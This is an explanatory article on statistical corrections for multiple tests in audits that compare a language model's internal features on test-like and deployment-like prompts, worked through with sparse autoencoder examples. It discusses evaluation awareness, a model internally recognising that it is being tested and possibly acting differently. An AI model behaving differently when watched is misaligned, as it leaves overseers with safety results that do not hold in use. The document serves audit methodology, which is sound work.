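# Multiple-Testing Control in Audits of AI Model Internals for Differences Between Testing and Deployment

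## What does an audit for deployment-dependent differences compare?

An auditor looks inside a language model for signs that it works differently under test than in everyday use. The auditor compares the model's internal activity on two sets of prompts, one resembling an evaluation and the other resembling deployment, across thousands of internal features at a time. Some of those features will differ between the two sets by chance, however the model works. Multiple-testing control is the part of statistics that deals with such chance findings when a researcher runs many tests at once.

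### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called activations. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to one running list, the residual stream. Auditors usually measure activations there.

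A single entry in the list rarely has a single meaning, since the same entry can be large in several unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has entries by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to find such directions. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives the usual training objective:

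$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{enc}(x)\rVert_1\right]$$

Here *x* is the list of activations at one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer list, and the decoder rebuilds *x* from that list. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total size of the entries in the long list, which pushes most of them to zero. Each nonzero entry multiplies a fixed direction, and the sum of these scaled directions is the reconstruction. A feature (many papers say "latent") is one of these directions, which researchers try to interpret as a concept. It "fires" on a token when its entry is above zero. Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 features for one layer of the small model Pythia-70M.

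A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers have identified as carrying out a particular behaviour. Circuits can be quite specific. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects scored 0.0 on the test for a different task, while that task's own circuit scored between 0.911 and 0.964 in models of 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. An auditor can ask whether the same circuit produces a behaviour in testing and in deployment, or whether the same features fire. The walk-through below uses features because comparing them involves thousands of tests.

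### One model, two kinds of prompt

In a context contrast, the auditor runs the same model weights on test-like and deployment-like prompts and looks for internal differences.

The reason for such an audit is that test results describe deployment only if the model works the same way in both. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this a silent assumption of safety benchmarks and point out that if it fails, a good score is only an upper bound on how safely the model behaves in use. The best-known way it can fail is through evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, internal or stated, that it is being tested.

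Audits examine internals because a model's answers may not reveal whether it distinguishes testing from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that evaluation prompts could be told from deployment prompts better than chance using the activations of each of the six models studied, yet an automated judge saw no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. However, a context contrast picks up any difference between the two sets of prompts, including topic or layout, not just evaluation awareness.

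Comparing two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, is a different exercise that uses much the same tools. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers ran the same prompts through an early snapshot and the final model, averaged each feature's activation over tokens, and ranked the features by how much they had changed. On several sets of misalignment tests, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most. Such a ranking shows what changed during training, but not whether the final model works differently in testing and in deployment, because each comparison uses only one set of prompts. To find out whether the gap between contexts had widened during training, an auditor would have to measure both checkpoints on both kinds of prompt.

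A separate problem is that users may not receive the model that the auditor examined. A provider can change a served system by updating or compressing the weights, revising the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), swapping a safety filter or routing requests elsewhere. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define silent updates as changes that affect users without public disclosure. They examined nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosting services, and found none that published enough for an outsider to verify that the served model is the one in the safety documents. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a review of 13 providers, reaches the same result. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat", which stayed available from May 2024 while the model behind it went through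 several versions. A context contrast cannot detect such a substitution because it examines only one set of weights. Its result applies to what users receive only if they get those weights in a comparable set-up.

### An audit from start to finish

An audit begins with two sets of prompts. Heidari and colleagues took 200 deployment prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 200 evaluation prompts from two benchmarks, with 100 school mathematics problems from one and 100 questions that test truthfulness from the other. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) also uses 200 items of each kind, from a dataset made for the purpose. A few hundred prompts is a small sample compared with tens of thousands of features. The source of the prompts also matters, because school mathematics differs from casual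 chat in subject, length and format as well as in context.

The auditor then runs the model on every prompt, saves the activations at one or more layers and passes them through the SAE. The saved activations can cover the prompt alone or the model's reply as well. If they include the reply, a feature for "artificial scenario" may be high only because the model has just written that the scenario looks artificial. For this reason, Anthropic gave more weight to the result from one test set in which it recorded only the prompts.

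A prompt of 300 tokens yields 300 values for every feature, which the auditor must reduce to one. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, measure how far the activations at each token point along a chosen direction, then average over all tokens. Their direction comes from pairs of contrasting prompts rather than an SAE, but the same averaging works for an SAE feature. The auditor can instead keep only the value at the last token. This choice can decide the outcome. In Nemotron3-49B, one of the models that Heidari and colleagues studied, the last-token score separated the two kinds of prompt in the earliest layers and then fell to about chance, whereas the average over tokens also separated them in the middle layers. A cruder measure records only whether the feature fired anywhere in the prompt.

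For each feature, the auditor averages the per-prompt numbers within each set of prompts, subtracts one average from the other, and ranks the features by the size of the difference. The top-ranked features are the candidates. The closest published example appears to be an exploratory analysis of Gemma-3-1B-Instruct by Nayan and colleagues. Feature 4 averaged 14.98 on deployment prompts and 5.54 on evaluation prompts, while feature 15800 averaged 1.30 on deployment prompts and 6.15 on evaluation prompts. One of the SAE tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also selects the features with the largest difference in mean activation, in order to find those associated with an unwanted correlation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) note in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that researchers also use correlations and separate significance tests for each feature.

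Researchers report only the top-ranked features, with labels. They label a feature by looking at the text on which it fires most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. Feature 15800 promotes "Statements" and words of similar meaning in Hindi and Spanish, which fits the wording of benchmark questions. Nayan and colleagues traced most of the other high-ranking features to formatting.

Some auditing tools also prune the list. In *AuditBench* (2026), a tool for an automated auditor records features on 50 prompts, keeps the 50 strongest at each token, and has a language model discard those that look low-level or syntactic. Pruning makes a list easier to read, but an auditor who prunes after seeing the differences still has to count every feature compared when correcting for multiple tests, because any of them could have ranked at the top.

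A feature's high rank is also weak evidence of its influence. In an example that Guo and colleagues picked after their main analysis, Gemma-2-9B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Chance affects this procedure in several places. The prompts are a sample, and another 200 conversations from WildChat would give different averages. Replies, where the audit includes them, can vary from run to run. The features also depend partly on chance, because an SAE's training starts from random values. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) is about matching features between SAEs trained from different starting values.

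With thousands of features, the ranking matters most. A feature can rank near the top because its true difference is large or because chance inflated the difference in this sample, and sorting favours features for which both hold. The measured difference of a top feature therefore tends to exceed the true one. One remedy is to choose features on one half of the data and measure them on the other, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* does with its documents.

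### One feature, 400 prompts

Suppose an auditor chooses one feature before looking at any data and finds that it fires on 12 of 200 test prompts (6%) and 5 of 200 deployment prompts (2.5%). The auditor then has to judge whether the difference is real.

The null hypothesis is that the feature fires equally often in both contexts and the observed gap is due to chance. If so, the labels "test" and "deployment" have no bearing on which 17 prompts made the feature fire. If we repeatedly split all 400 prompts at random into two groups of 200, about 13 in 100 splits would divide those 17 at least as unevenly as 12 to 5, in either direction. That share, about 0.13, is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

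*FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that configure software, used the same kind of count to compare two models. It tried all 16,384 ways of swapping or keeping the models' labels across 14 groups of tasks. Only 24 of them gave a gap as large as the real one, so the p-value was 0.0015.

Researchers often call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The feature in the example narrowly misses this threshold. If one more of the 17 prompts had come from the test set, making the split 13 to 4, the p-value would have been 0.04. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because it is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true.

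A test gives a false positive when its result is significant for a feature that does not differ. A valid test with a threshold of 0.05 does this for at most 5% of such features. A test can also miss a difference that exists. Its power is the probability of detecting one, which depends on the size of the difference and the number of prompts. If the feature's true rates were 6% and 2.5%, an auditor who repeated the test with 200 new prompts on each side would get a significant result only about one time in three. A p-value of 0.13 is therefore poor grounds for either reporting a difference or ruling one out.

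This reasoning holds for a feature named in advance. An auditor who tested every feature of the Pythia-70M dictionary would have 32,768 p-values and would naturally report the smallest. The risk of a false positive for a feature picked this way is no longer 5%. Statisticians instead use error rates that cover the whole list of tests. The main ones are the family-wise error rate (FWER), which is the probability of at least one false finding among all the tests, and the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false findings among those reported.

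## How many false findings does a scan of thousands of features produce?

Suppose an auditor compares all 32,768 features of the Pythia-70M dictionary on test and deployment prompts, and none of them truly differs. A test with a threshold of 0.05 will still flag about 1,638 of them, or 5%. This assumes the p-values are accurate, which the auditor has to check separately. The strongest false finding would look convincing on its own. If the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would fall below 0.0001 in about 96 of 100 such audits.

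Enkhbayar writes that interpretability researchers often handle this problem by picking features that look interpretable, setting an arbitrary threshold on activation strength, or reporting correlations without correcting for the number of comparisons. None of these methods limits the number of false findings. A multiple-testing correction does, but the auditor first has to decide which kind of error to limit.

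### Two error rates

Let *m* be the number of tests, *R* the number of features the auditor reports, and *V* the number of reported features that do not truly differ. The auditor knows *m* and *R* but never *V*. In these terms, the family-wise error rate (FWER) and the false discovery rate (FDR) are:

$$\mathrm{FWER} = P(V \ge 1) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

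The FWER rises quickly with the number of tests. With 14 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold and no real differences, it is 51%, and with 32,768 it is practically 100%. The "max" in the formula for the FDR sets the false share to zero when the auditor reports nothing.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the FDR as a less strict target than the FWER and showed how the two are related. If no feature differs, every finding is false, so the false share is 1 when there are any findings and 0 when there are none, and the FDR equals the FWER. If some features do differ, the FDR is at most as large as the FWER and can be much smaller. A method that keeps the FWER below 5% therefore also keeps the FDR below 5%, but a method that keeps the FDR below 5% may not keep the FWER below 5%.

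The choice between controlling the FWER and the FDR depends on what the auditor wants to claim. "Feature 15800 differs between testing and deployment" is a claim about one feature, and it is either right or wrong, so the auditor should control the FWER. For a list of candidates for further study, the FDR is more suitable, because the follow-up can remove some of the false ones. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals for possible drugs, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but too many false leads would burden the next phase. Pan (2013), in *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies*, reports a preference for the FDR when geneticists screen large numbers of markers. A scan of SAE features is usually a screen of this kind.

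An auditor may also want to claim that the model differs somewhere, without saying where. Controlling the FDR is enough for that, because if nothing differs, an auditor who controls the FDR at 5% will report one or more features at most 5% of the time.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The simplest way to control the FWER is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the dictionary's 32,768 features, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0000015. Each feature without a real difference then has at most that probability of a false positive. The probability of at least one false positive among them is no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities, which is at most 0.05. This limit holds however the tests are correlated.

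This cut-off is hard to meet in an audit with 400 prompts. The feature in the earlier example fired on 17 of them. Even if all 17 had been test prompts, the p-value would have been about 0.00001, which is still too large. A feature that never fired on deployment prompts would have to fire on at least 20 of the 200 test prompts to pass.

Holm's method, published in 1979, also controls the FWER and always finds at least as much as Bonferroni. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1), the third with 0.05/(*m* − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This can help with 15 tests but hardly matters with 32,768, because after 37 p-values have passed, the divisor has only fallen to 32,731.

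### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The usual way to control the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), which has five steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable FDR, *q*, before looking at the results.
2. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the p-value at rank *i* its own cut-off, *i* × *q*/*m*.
4. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its cut-off.
5. Report the feature at that rank and every feature ranked above it.

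The search in step 4 covers the whole list, so a feature that misses its own cut-off still goes into the report if one further down meets its cut-off.

Benjamini and Hochberg demonstrated the procedure on a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. One part of the trial had 15 comparisons of events after treatment began, including deaths in hospital, and nine had p-values below 0.05. The table gives the five smallest p-values and the ninth smallest, with cut-offs for an error rate of 5%.

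| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | BH cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0033 | 0.0071 | 0.0300 |

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the first three results, which concern allergic reactions and bleeding. BH also keeps the fourth, the difference in mortality. The trial's researchers had claimed lower mortality without correcting for multiple tests. Benjamini and Hochberg concluded that the claim holds under FDR control but not under FWER control.

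If the auditor reports every feature with a p-value at or below *t*, at most about *m* × *t* of them should be false positives. Dividing *m* × *t* by the number of reported features gives an estimate of the share that are false positives. Under BH, the auditor reports the longest list for which this estimate is no higher than *q*.

Now suppose that 100 of the 32,768 features truly differ and that 80 of them have p-values small enough to pass. BH at 10% then lists about 89 features, with a cut-off near 0.00027. Multiplying 32,768 by that cut-off gives about 9 expected false positives, or a tenth of the list.

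The next table compares this list with the alternatives, assuming that the 100 real differences are equally large and that the test statistics are normally distributed.

| Rule | Cut-off | Real differences found | Expected false findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 99 | 1,633 |
| BH at 10% | 0.00027 | 80 | 9 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.0000015 | 37 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, about 94% of the reported features are false. Bonferroni nearly always removes all the false ones, but misses 63 of the 100 real differences. Benjamini and Hochberg found a smaller gap in detection between Bonferroni and their own procedure (BH) in their simulations, which had far fewer tests. In one case with 32 real effects of varying size, Bonferroni detected 42% of them and BH detected 65%.

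The BH cut-off is more lenient when real differences are more common. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), an early use of BH on network internals, tested whether clusters of neurons were more important or coherent than random groups. At an FDR of 5%, the largest p-value to pass was 0.025, which is possible only if at least half of the tests pass. In an audit where 100 features in 32,768 differ, the cut-off would be about a hundred times stricter.

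Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. SAE features are correlated, and auditors have to deal with that separately.

### One list can be worse than the average

An FDR of 10% is an average over many imagined repetitions of the audit, including those that find nothing, so the false share of any one list can be higher. In the dictionary example, suppose the tests are independent, the cut-off stays at 0.00027 and 80 real differences pass every time. The number of false features would still vary around 9. In about 7 audits in 100, the list would contain 14 or more false features, or about 15% or more of its entries.

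The false share of a single list can be much higher than 10% if the model does not differ at all between testing and deployment. With independent tests, an auditor using BH at 10% would then report nothing in nine audits out of ten, and every finding in the tenth would be false. The false share still averages 10% across the ten audits, as intended, but someone who read only the tenth would not know that its findings were false. If auditors publish only the scans that find something, the average false share of the published lists will be higher than 10%.

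Benjamini and Hochberg concluded that the share of false findings in each list cannot be controlled. If no feature differs, reporting even one makes that share 100%.

A method that controls the FDR at 10% limits the expected share of false positives over repeated studies, but the share in any one study could be higher. This is easy to misstate when writing up results. Enkhbayar selected 129 features with such a method and suggested that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which the method does not guarantee.

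An auditor can make a stronger statement by limiting the upper tail of the false share instead of its average. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (Roquain, 2010) describes methods for doing this. For example, an auditor could require that the false share exceed 10% in no more than 5% of audits. This stricter requirement usually shortens the list of findings.

### Picking features from a corrected list

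Most auditors would read the labels of the 89 features and concentrate on those that seem to be about deception or being watched. But the guarantee covers the list as a whole and does not carry over to a part of it.

Suppose one in ten features in the dictionary has an alarming label, and all 100 real differences concern formatting. False positives can occur anywhere in the dictionary, so on average about 0.9 of the 9 false findings will have an alarming label. About six audits in ten will report at least one feature with an alarming label, and all such features will be false findings, even though only about 10% of the whole list is false.

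Removing uninteresting features causes the same problem. Suppose the 100 real differences are ones the auditor cares about, and another 1,000 features respond to formatting so strongly that they all pass. The longer list raises the BH cut-off from 0.00027 to about 0.0037, so about 94 of the 100 interesting differences pass, along with 117 false ones. The list has 1,211 features, and slightly under 10% are false. If the auditor then discards the 1,000 formatting features, 211 remain, and more than half of those are false. This could easily happen, since Nayan and colleagues traced most of their high-ranking features to formatting.

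Statisticians know the problem from other fields. In *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control*, Goeman, de Heide and Solari (2025) criticise the common practice in bioinformatics of dropping significant results with small estimated effects. In *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018) give an example with hypotheses arranged in a tree, such as disease categories and their subcategories. Keeping only the most specific findings raised the share of false findings from one in six to one in three.

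The FDR guarantee for a corrected list does not carry over to features selected from it when the selected kind of feature is less likely to have a real difference. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) argues instead that users can pick important discoveries from the list and keep the guarantee, provided that they choose independently of the p-values and the tests are independent. Selecting by the alarming labels in the example satisfies this condition if someone wrote the labels before the audit, but the selected features are still all false. The paper's argument does hold for a random selection from the list.

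One way to avoid the problem is to control the FWER. If the full list probably contains no false findings, any part of it probably contains none either. Another way is to decide which features matter before comparing the contexts. If the auditor marks the 3,277 features with alarming labels in advance and tests only those, BH applies to that group alone.

Katsevich and colleagues offer a third method, Focused BH, for when the auditor can specify the filter in advance but not its result. It estimates the false share by dividing *m* × *t* by the number of features left after filtering, rather than the number before. If 10 features remain, the cut-off at an FDR of 10% can be no higher than 10 × 0.1/32,768, or about 0.00003. They proved that the method controls the FDR under certain conditions on the filter and on the dependence between tests.

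An auditor who wants to choose findings after seeing the results needs a different kind of guarantee. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) describes a method that lets the user pick any set of findings and then calculate an upper limit on how many are false. The method tests combinations of hypotheses as well as single ones. In the paper's example with three hypotheses, only the first is significant on its own, but the method also rejects the hypothesis that the second and third are both null. A user who picks those two can therefore be confident that at least one is a real finding, without knowing which. The limits hold for all possible choices at once, so they remain valid even if the user looks at the results before choosing.

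The drawback is that, according to *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012), power starts to fall quickly once there are hundreds of hypotheses, because the limit has to hold for so many sets of them. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) develops the approach for larger problems. Whether it would give useful limits for tens of thousands of SAE features is an open question.

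### What counts as one family of tests?

All these corrections depend on *m*, the number of tests in the family. A family is the set of tests that the error rate covers. The auditor has to define it, and the definition can change which results pass. The heart attack trial had 40 comparisons, which Benjamini and Hochberg divided into four families of 11, 8, 6 and 15. The mortality result passed in the family of 15, where the fourth cut-off was 0.0133. If all 40 had been one family and the other 25 had no small p-values, the fourth cut-off would have been 0.005 and the mortality result would have failed.

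An audit of model internals can involve many more tests than features. Suppose an auditor scans six layers, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features. The auditor summarises each feature by its average over tokens and by its value at the last token. For each summary, the auditor compares the average activation and how often the feature fires, using two pairs of prompt sets. The family then has 32,768 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 tests, or about 1.57 million. Without a correction, about 79,000 would be significant by chance. The Bonferroni cut-off falls to about 0.00000003. Trying a second SAE on each layer would double the number of tests.

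BH handles a large family better, but only if the extra tests also contain real differences. If each of the six layers had 100 differences like those in the earlier example, the cut-off would stay near 0.00027. If only one layer had them, the cut-off would fall to about 0.00004, and the auditor would find about 64 of the 100 differences instead of 80.

An auditor can make the family smaller before testing. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768. For 512 tests, the Bonferroni cut-off is about 0.0001. Selecting features by average activation is legitimate because it ignores the labels being tested (positive and negative reviews in Enkhbayar's study, test and deployment prompts in an audit). Keeping the 512 features that differ most between contexts would not reduce *m*, because that selection uses the labels. The result applies only to the 512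 features tested, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selection may miss rare but important ones.

An auditor can also split the tests into several families, but this changes the claim. Guo and colleagues applied BH separately to each of the eleven tasks in their study, which suits claims about one task at a time. If nothing differed in any of eleven independent families, an auditor who used BH at 10% in each would have a 69% chance of at least one false finding. Reporting only the families with findings would hide this risk. For tests that fall into natural groups, such as layers, *The p-filter* (2015) describes a method that controls the FDR for individual tests and for groups at the same time.

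*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examines how changes to prompts relate to language model performance, and treats all 60 combinations of prompt feature and task group as one declared family. If there were no real effects, about three combinations would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, and two of those passed BH at 5%. The paper presents those two as confirmed and the other nine as suggestions for further work. Readers can judge that distinction because they know there were 60 tests.

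Readers often do not know how many scans an auditor ran. An auditor might try three layers, two ways of summarising tokens and two sets of deployment prompts, then report only the scan with the clearest result. If nothing differs, each of these 12 scans has a 10% chance of flagging at least one feature with BH at 10%. If the scans were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of them flagged something. Scans of the same model overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 10%. The published scan would look properly corrected, with a stated *m* of 32,768 and an FDR of 10%.

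This can happen even if the auditor doesn't run all 12 scans. If the auditor plots all the layers and then tests the one where the contexts seem furthest apart, the effect is similar, although the record shows only one test. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that hypotheses suggested by the data can require a modified procedure.

An auditor who keeps a record of every layer, summary, prompt set and SAE tried can include them all in *m*. The auditor can also explore freely, choose a small number of features and test them on new prompts. If the auditor chooses 20 features and fixes the method before testing them, the second family has 20 tests and the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0025.

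## How is a valid p-value obtained for one feature?

The guarantees of Bonferroni, Holm and BH hold only if each p-value is valid at very small thresholds as well as at 0.05. The BH cut-off in the dictionary example is 0.00027, nearly 200 times stricter than 0.05, and a test that is roughly right at 0.05 can be badly wrong at that cut-off.

### Tokens, prompts and templates

A p-value depends on how large a gap chance alone would produce, which depends on the number of independent observations. An audit with 400 prompts of 300 tokens yields 120,000 values per feature, but these values are not independent, because a feature that fires on one token of a medical question is likely to fire on other tokens of the same question.

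A standard formula shows how much this matters. If observations come in groups of *n*, and two observations from the same group have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent observations by the factor

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

For 300 tokens and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 16, so gaps due to chance are about four times as wide as the auditor assumes. A test with a threshold of 0.05 would then flag about 62% of the features that do not differ. Reducing each prompt to one number before testing avoids this.

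Prompts can also come in groups, since benchmark items often share a template, and prompts in the same group are not independent. If both contexts have ten prompts per template, with a correlation of 0.3 within each template, the gaps that arise by chance are 1.9 times as wide as for independent prompts, and the test flags about 31% of the features that do not differ.

Several completions of one prompt also form a group. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied how small chat models answer introspective questions. In one experiment with 8 prompts and 12 completions of each, 87.5% of completions contained a disclaimer about being an AI. Treating all 96 completions as independent gave a 95% confidence interval of 79.4% to 92.7%. Resampling whole prompts instead gave a wider interval of 77.1% to 96.9%.

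Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, recommend choosing the unit before the analysis. They compare language models' accuracy on benchmarks, with benchmark items as the units. They average over details that the final claim does not mention, such as the wording of the instructions, and report results separately for any setting that it does mention, such as the number of solved examples in the prompt. In one comparison, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points without examples and led by 16.6 points with two, a reversal that an overall average would hide. They also compared models with themselves, using two halves of the set of prompt wordings. Their method produced a false winner in 3.6% of cases, against 18.7% for a comparison that pooled the settings.

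By the same rule, an auditor of internals would average over repeated replies to the same prompt. If the claim distinguishes between prompts with and without a system prompt, the auditor would analyse the two groups separately.

### Shuffling the labels

The random splits of 400 prompts in the earlier example were a permutation test. In general, the auditor shuffles the context labels *B* times and recomputes the gap between contexts after each shuffle. If *b* of the shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

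$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

The p-value of 0.13 in that example corresponds to about 130 of 999 shuffles. The auditor samples shuffles at random because there are about 10¹¹⁹ ways to split 400 prompts in half.

If the labels are unrelated to the feature, the real labelling is equivalent to one more random shuffle. The real gap is then equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 gaps. It is therefore among the *k* largest with probability *k*/(*B* + 1), which is also the p-value the formula gives for rank *k*. Ties only make the p-value larger.

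This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labels does not change the probability of any pattern in the data when the null hypothesis is true. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts breaks this assumption if the prompts come from templates. All prompts from a template really belong to one context, but the shuffles spread them across both, which makes the shuffled gaps too small. The auditor therefore has to shuffle the labels in a way that matches how the prompts were generated.

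| Design of the prompt sets | What the auditor shuffles |
|---|---|
| Independent prompts in each context | The labels of single prompts |
| Each test prompt has a deployment version | The two labels within each pair |
| Each template belongs to one context | The labels of whole templates |
| Each template has a test and a deployment version, with several prompts of each | The two labels within each template, for all its prompts at once |

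Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, proved that a test with randomly chosen shuffles is valid if the null hypothesis implies exchangeability and the possible shuffles form a mathematical group. A group includes the shuffle that leaves the labels unchanged, a shuffle to undo each one in the group, and a single shuffle equivalent to any two done in a row. All the schemes in the table meet this condition.

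The "balanced" shuffle, in which each new group takes exactly half its prompts from each context, does not give a valid p-value. Researchers have used it because it cancels any real difference between the contexts. But it also cancels the chance gap in the real split, so the shuffled gaps are too small and the test produces too many false positives.

The null hypothesis of a permutation test is exchangeability, which requires a feature to have the same distribution in both contexts, not just the same average. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 benchmark items and 100 deployment conversations, and a feature has the same average in both but twice the standard deviation in the conversations. A permutation test on the difference in averages would flag it about 25% of the time at a threshold of 0.05. Using equal numbers of prompts largely solves this, as does dividing the difference in averages by a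 standard error that allows the two contexts to have different variances.

### When there are few independent units

Shuffling whole templates can leave few possible arrangements. The permutation test in *FDE-Bench* swapped labels for 14 whole families of similar tasks, so it had only 16,384 arrangements, though that is enough to compare two agents.

In a scan of 32,768 features, 14 families would be too few. If the test counts gaps in either direction, the real arrangement and its mirror image always match the real gap, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.00012. BH at 10% could report features only if at least 40 of them reached this minimum, and Bonferroni could never report any. The auditor would need at least 21 families before one feature could pass Bonferroni, however many prompts each family contained.

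The problem is worse if the auditor wants to generalise to new sources of prompts. Heidari and colleagues used two benchmarks and one collection of conversations. If the auditor shuffles labels between whole sources, there are only three ways to label one of them "deployment", so no p-value can be below one third. Shuffling labels between individual prompts can show that a feature responds differently to these particular sources, but not that it distinguishes evaluations from deployment in general.

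There is a similar limit on how small the p-value can be for a feature that rarely fires. In an audit with 200 prompts per context, a feature that fires on five prompts cannot have a p-value below 0.06, even if all five come from the same context. To reach the cut-off of 0.00027, a feature has to fire on at least 13 prompts. An auditor can drop features that fire on fewer prompts than a fixed minimum and count only the rest in *m*, because this selection, like Enkhbayar's, does not use the labels.

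### How many shuffles does a scan need?

Some software reports *b*/*B* instead of (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is dangerous when there are many tests. If a gene does not differ, *b* is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *B*, so it is 0 with probability 1/(*B* + 1). In their example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes, none of which differ, with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes still get a p-value of exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction at any error rate. A similar scan of 32,768 features would produce about 33 such zeros.

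With the correct formula, no p-value from *B* shuffles can be below 1/(*B* + 1). To report a single feature out of 32,768, BH at 10% requires a p-value of at most 0.1/32,768, which takes about 328,000 shuffles. If 89 features pass together, the cut-off is 0.00027 and about 3,700 shuffles are enough. With only 1,000 shuffles, BH could report features only if at least 328 passed together, so an empty list might only mean that the auditor used too few shuffles.

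Running 328,000 shuffles is practical for a simple difference in averages. The auditor runs the model only once per prompt, then adds up the saved values in a different way for each shuffle. All the shuffles together take about 4 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do within minutes. The computation becomes impractical if the auditor has to train something, such as a classifier, for every shuffle.

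### The largest gap in each shuffle

An auditor who wants to control the FWER can manage with far fewer shuffles by using the maximum statistic. After each shuffle, the auditor computes the gap for every feature but keeps only the largest. If $t_j$ is the real gap for feature *j* and $M_k$ is the largest gap in shuffle *k*, both without regard to sign, the adjusted p-value is

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{k : M_k \ge t_j\}}{B + 1}$$

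The auditor reports every feature with an adjusted p-value of at most 0.05. If no feature differs, the largest real gap behaves like another shuffled maximum, so it ranks among the top 5% of maxima, and leads to a false report, at most 5% of the time. This limit on false reports also holds when some features differ, as long as the others are jointly exchangeable. The adjusted p-values account for the number of features, so 999 shuffles are enough for a dictionary of any size.

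Each shuffle applies the same new labels to all features, which preserves the correlations between them. This can make the test more powerful than Bonferroni. If the 32,768 features came in sets of ten that always fired together, there would be only about 3,277 distinct tests. The cut-off from the maximum statistic would then be about ten times more lenient than Bonferroni's, even if the auditor didn't know about the sets.

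The method also handles a search over layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined claims that the internal representations of different neural networks become more alike as the networks grow. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity. In simulations with unrelated random data, this maximum was higher for networks with more layers because there were more pairs to choose from. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not remove this bias. It disappeared when Gröger and colleagues applied the same shuffle to all layers and recomputed the maximum each time, which is the "maxT" procedure that Westfall and Young published in 1993.

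After the correction, the correlation between real models' similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear centered kernel alignment, a widely used similarity measure. Part of that drop came from correcting a second bias, caused by network width. For a measure based on which items are each other's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. An auditor who scans six layers can use the same method by taking each maximum over all 196,608 features.

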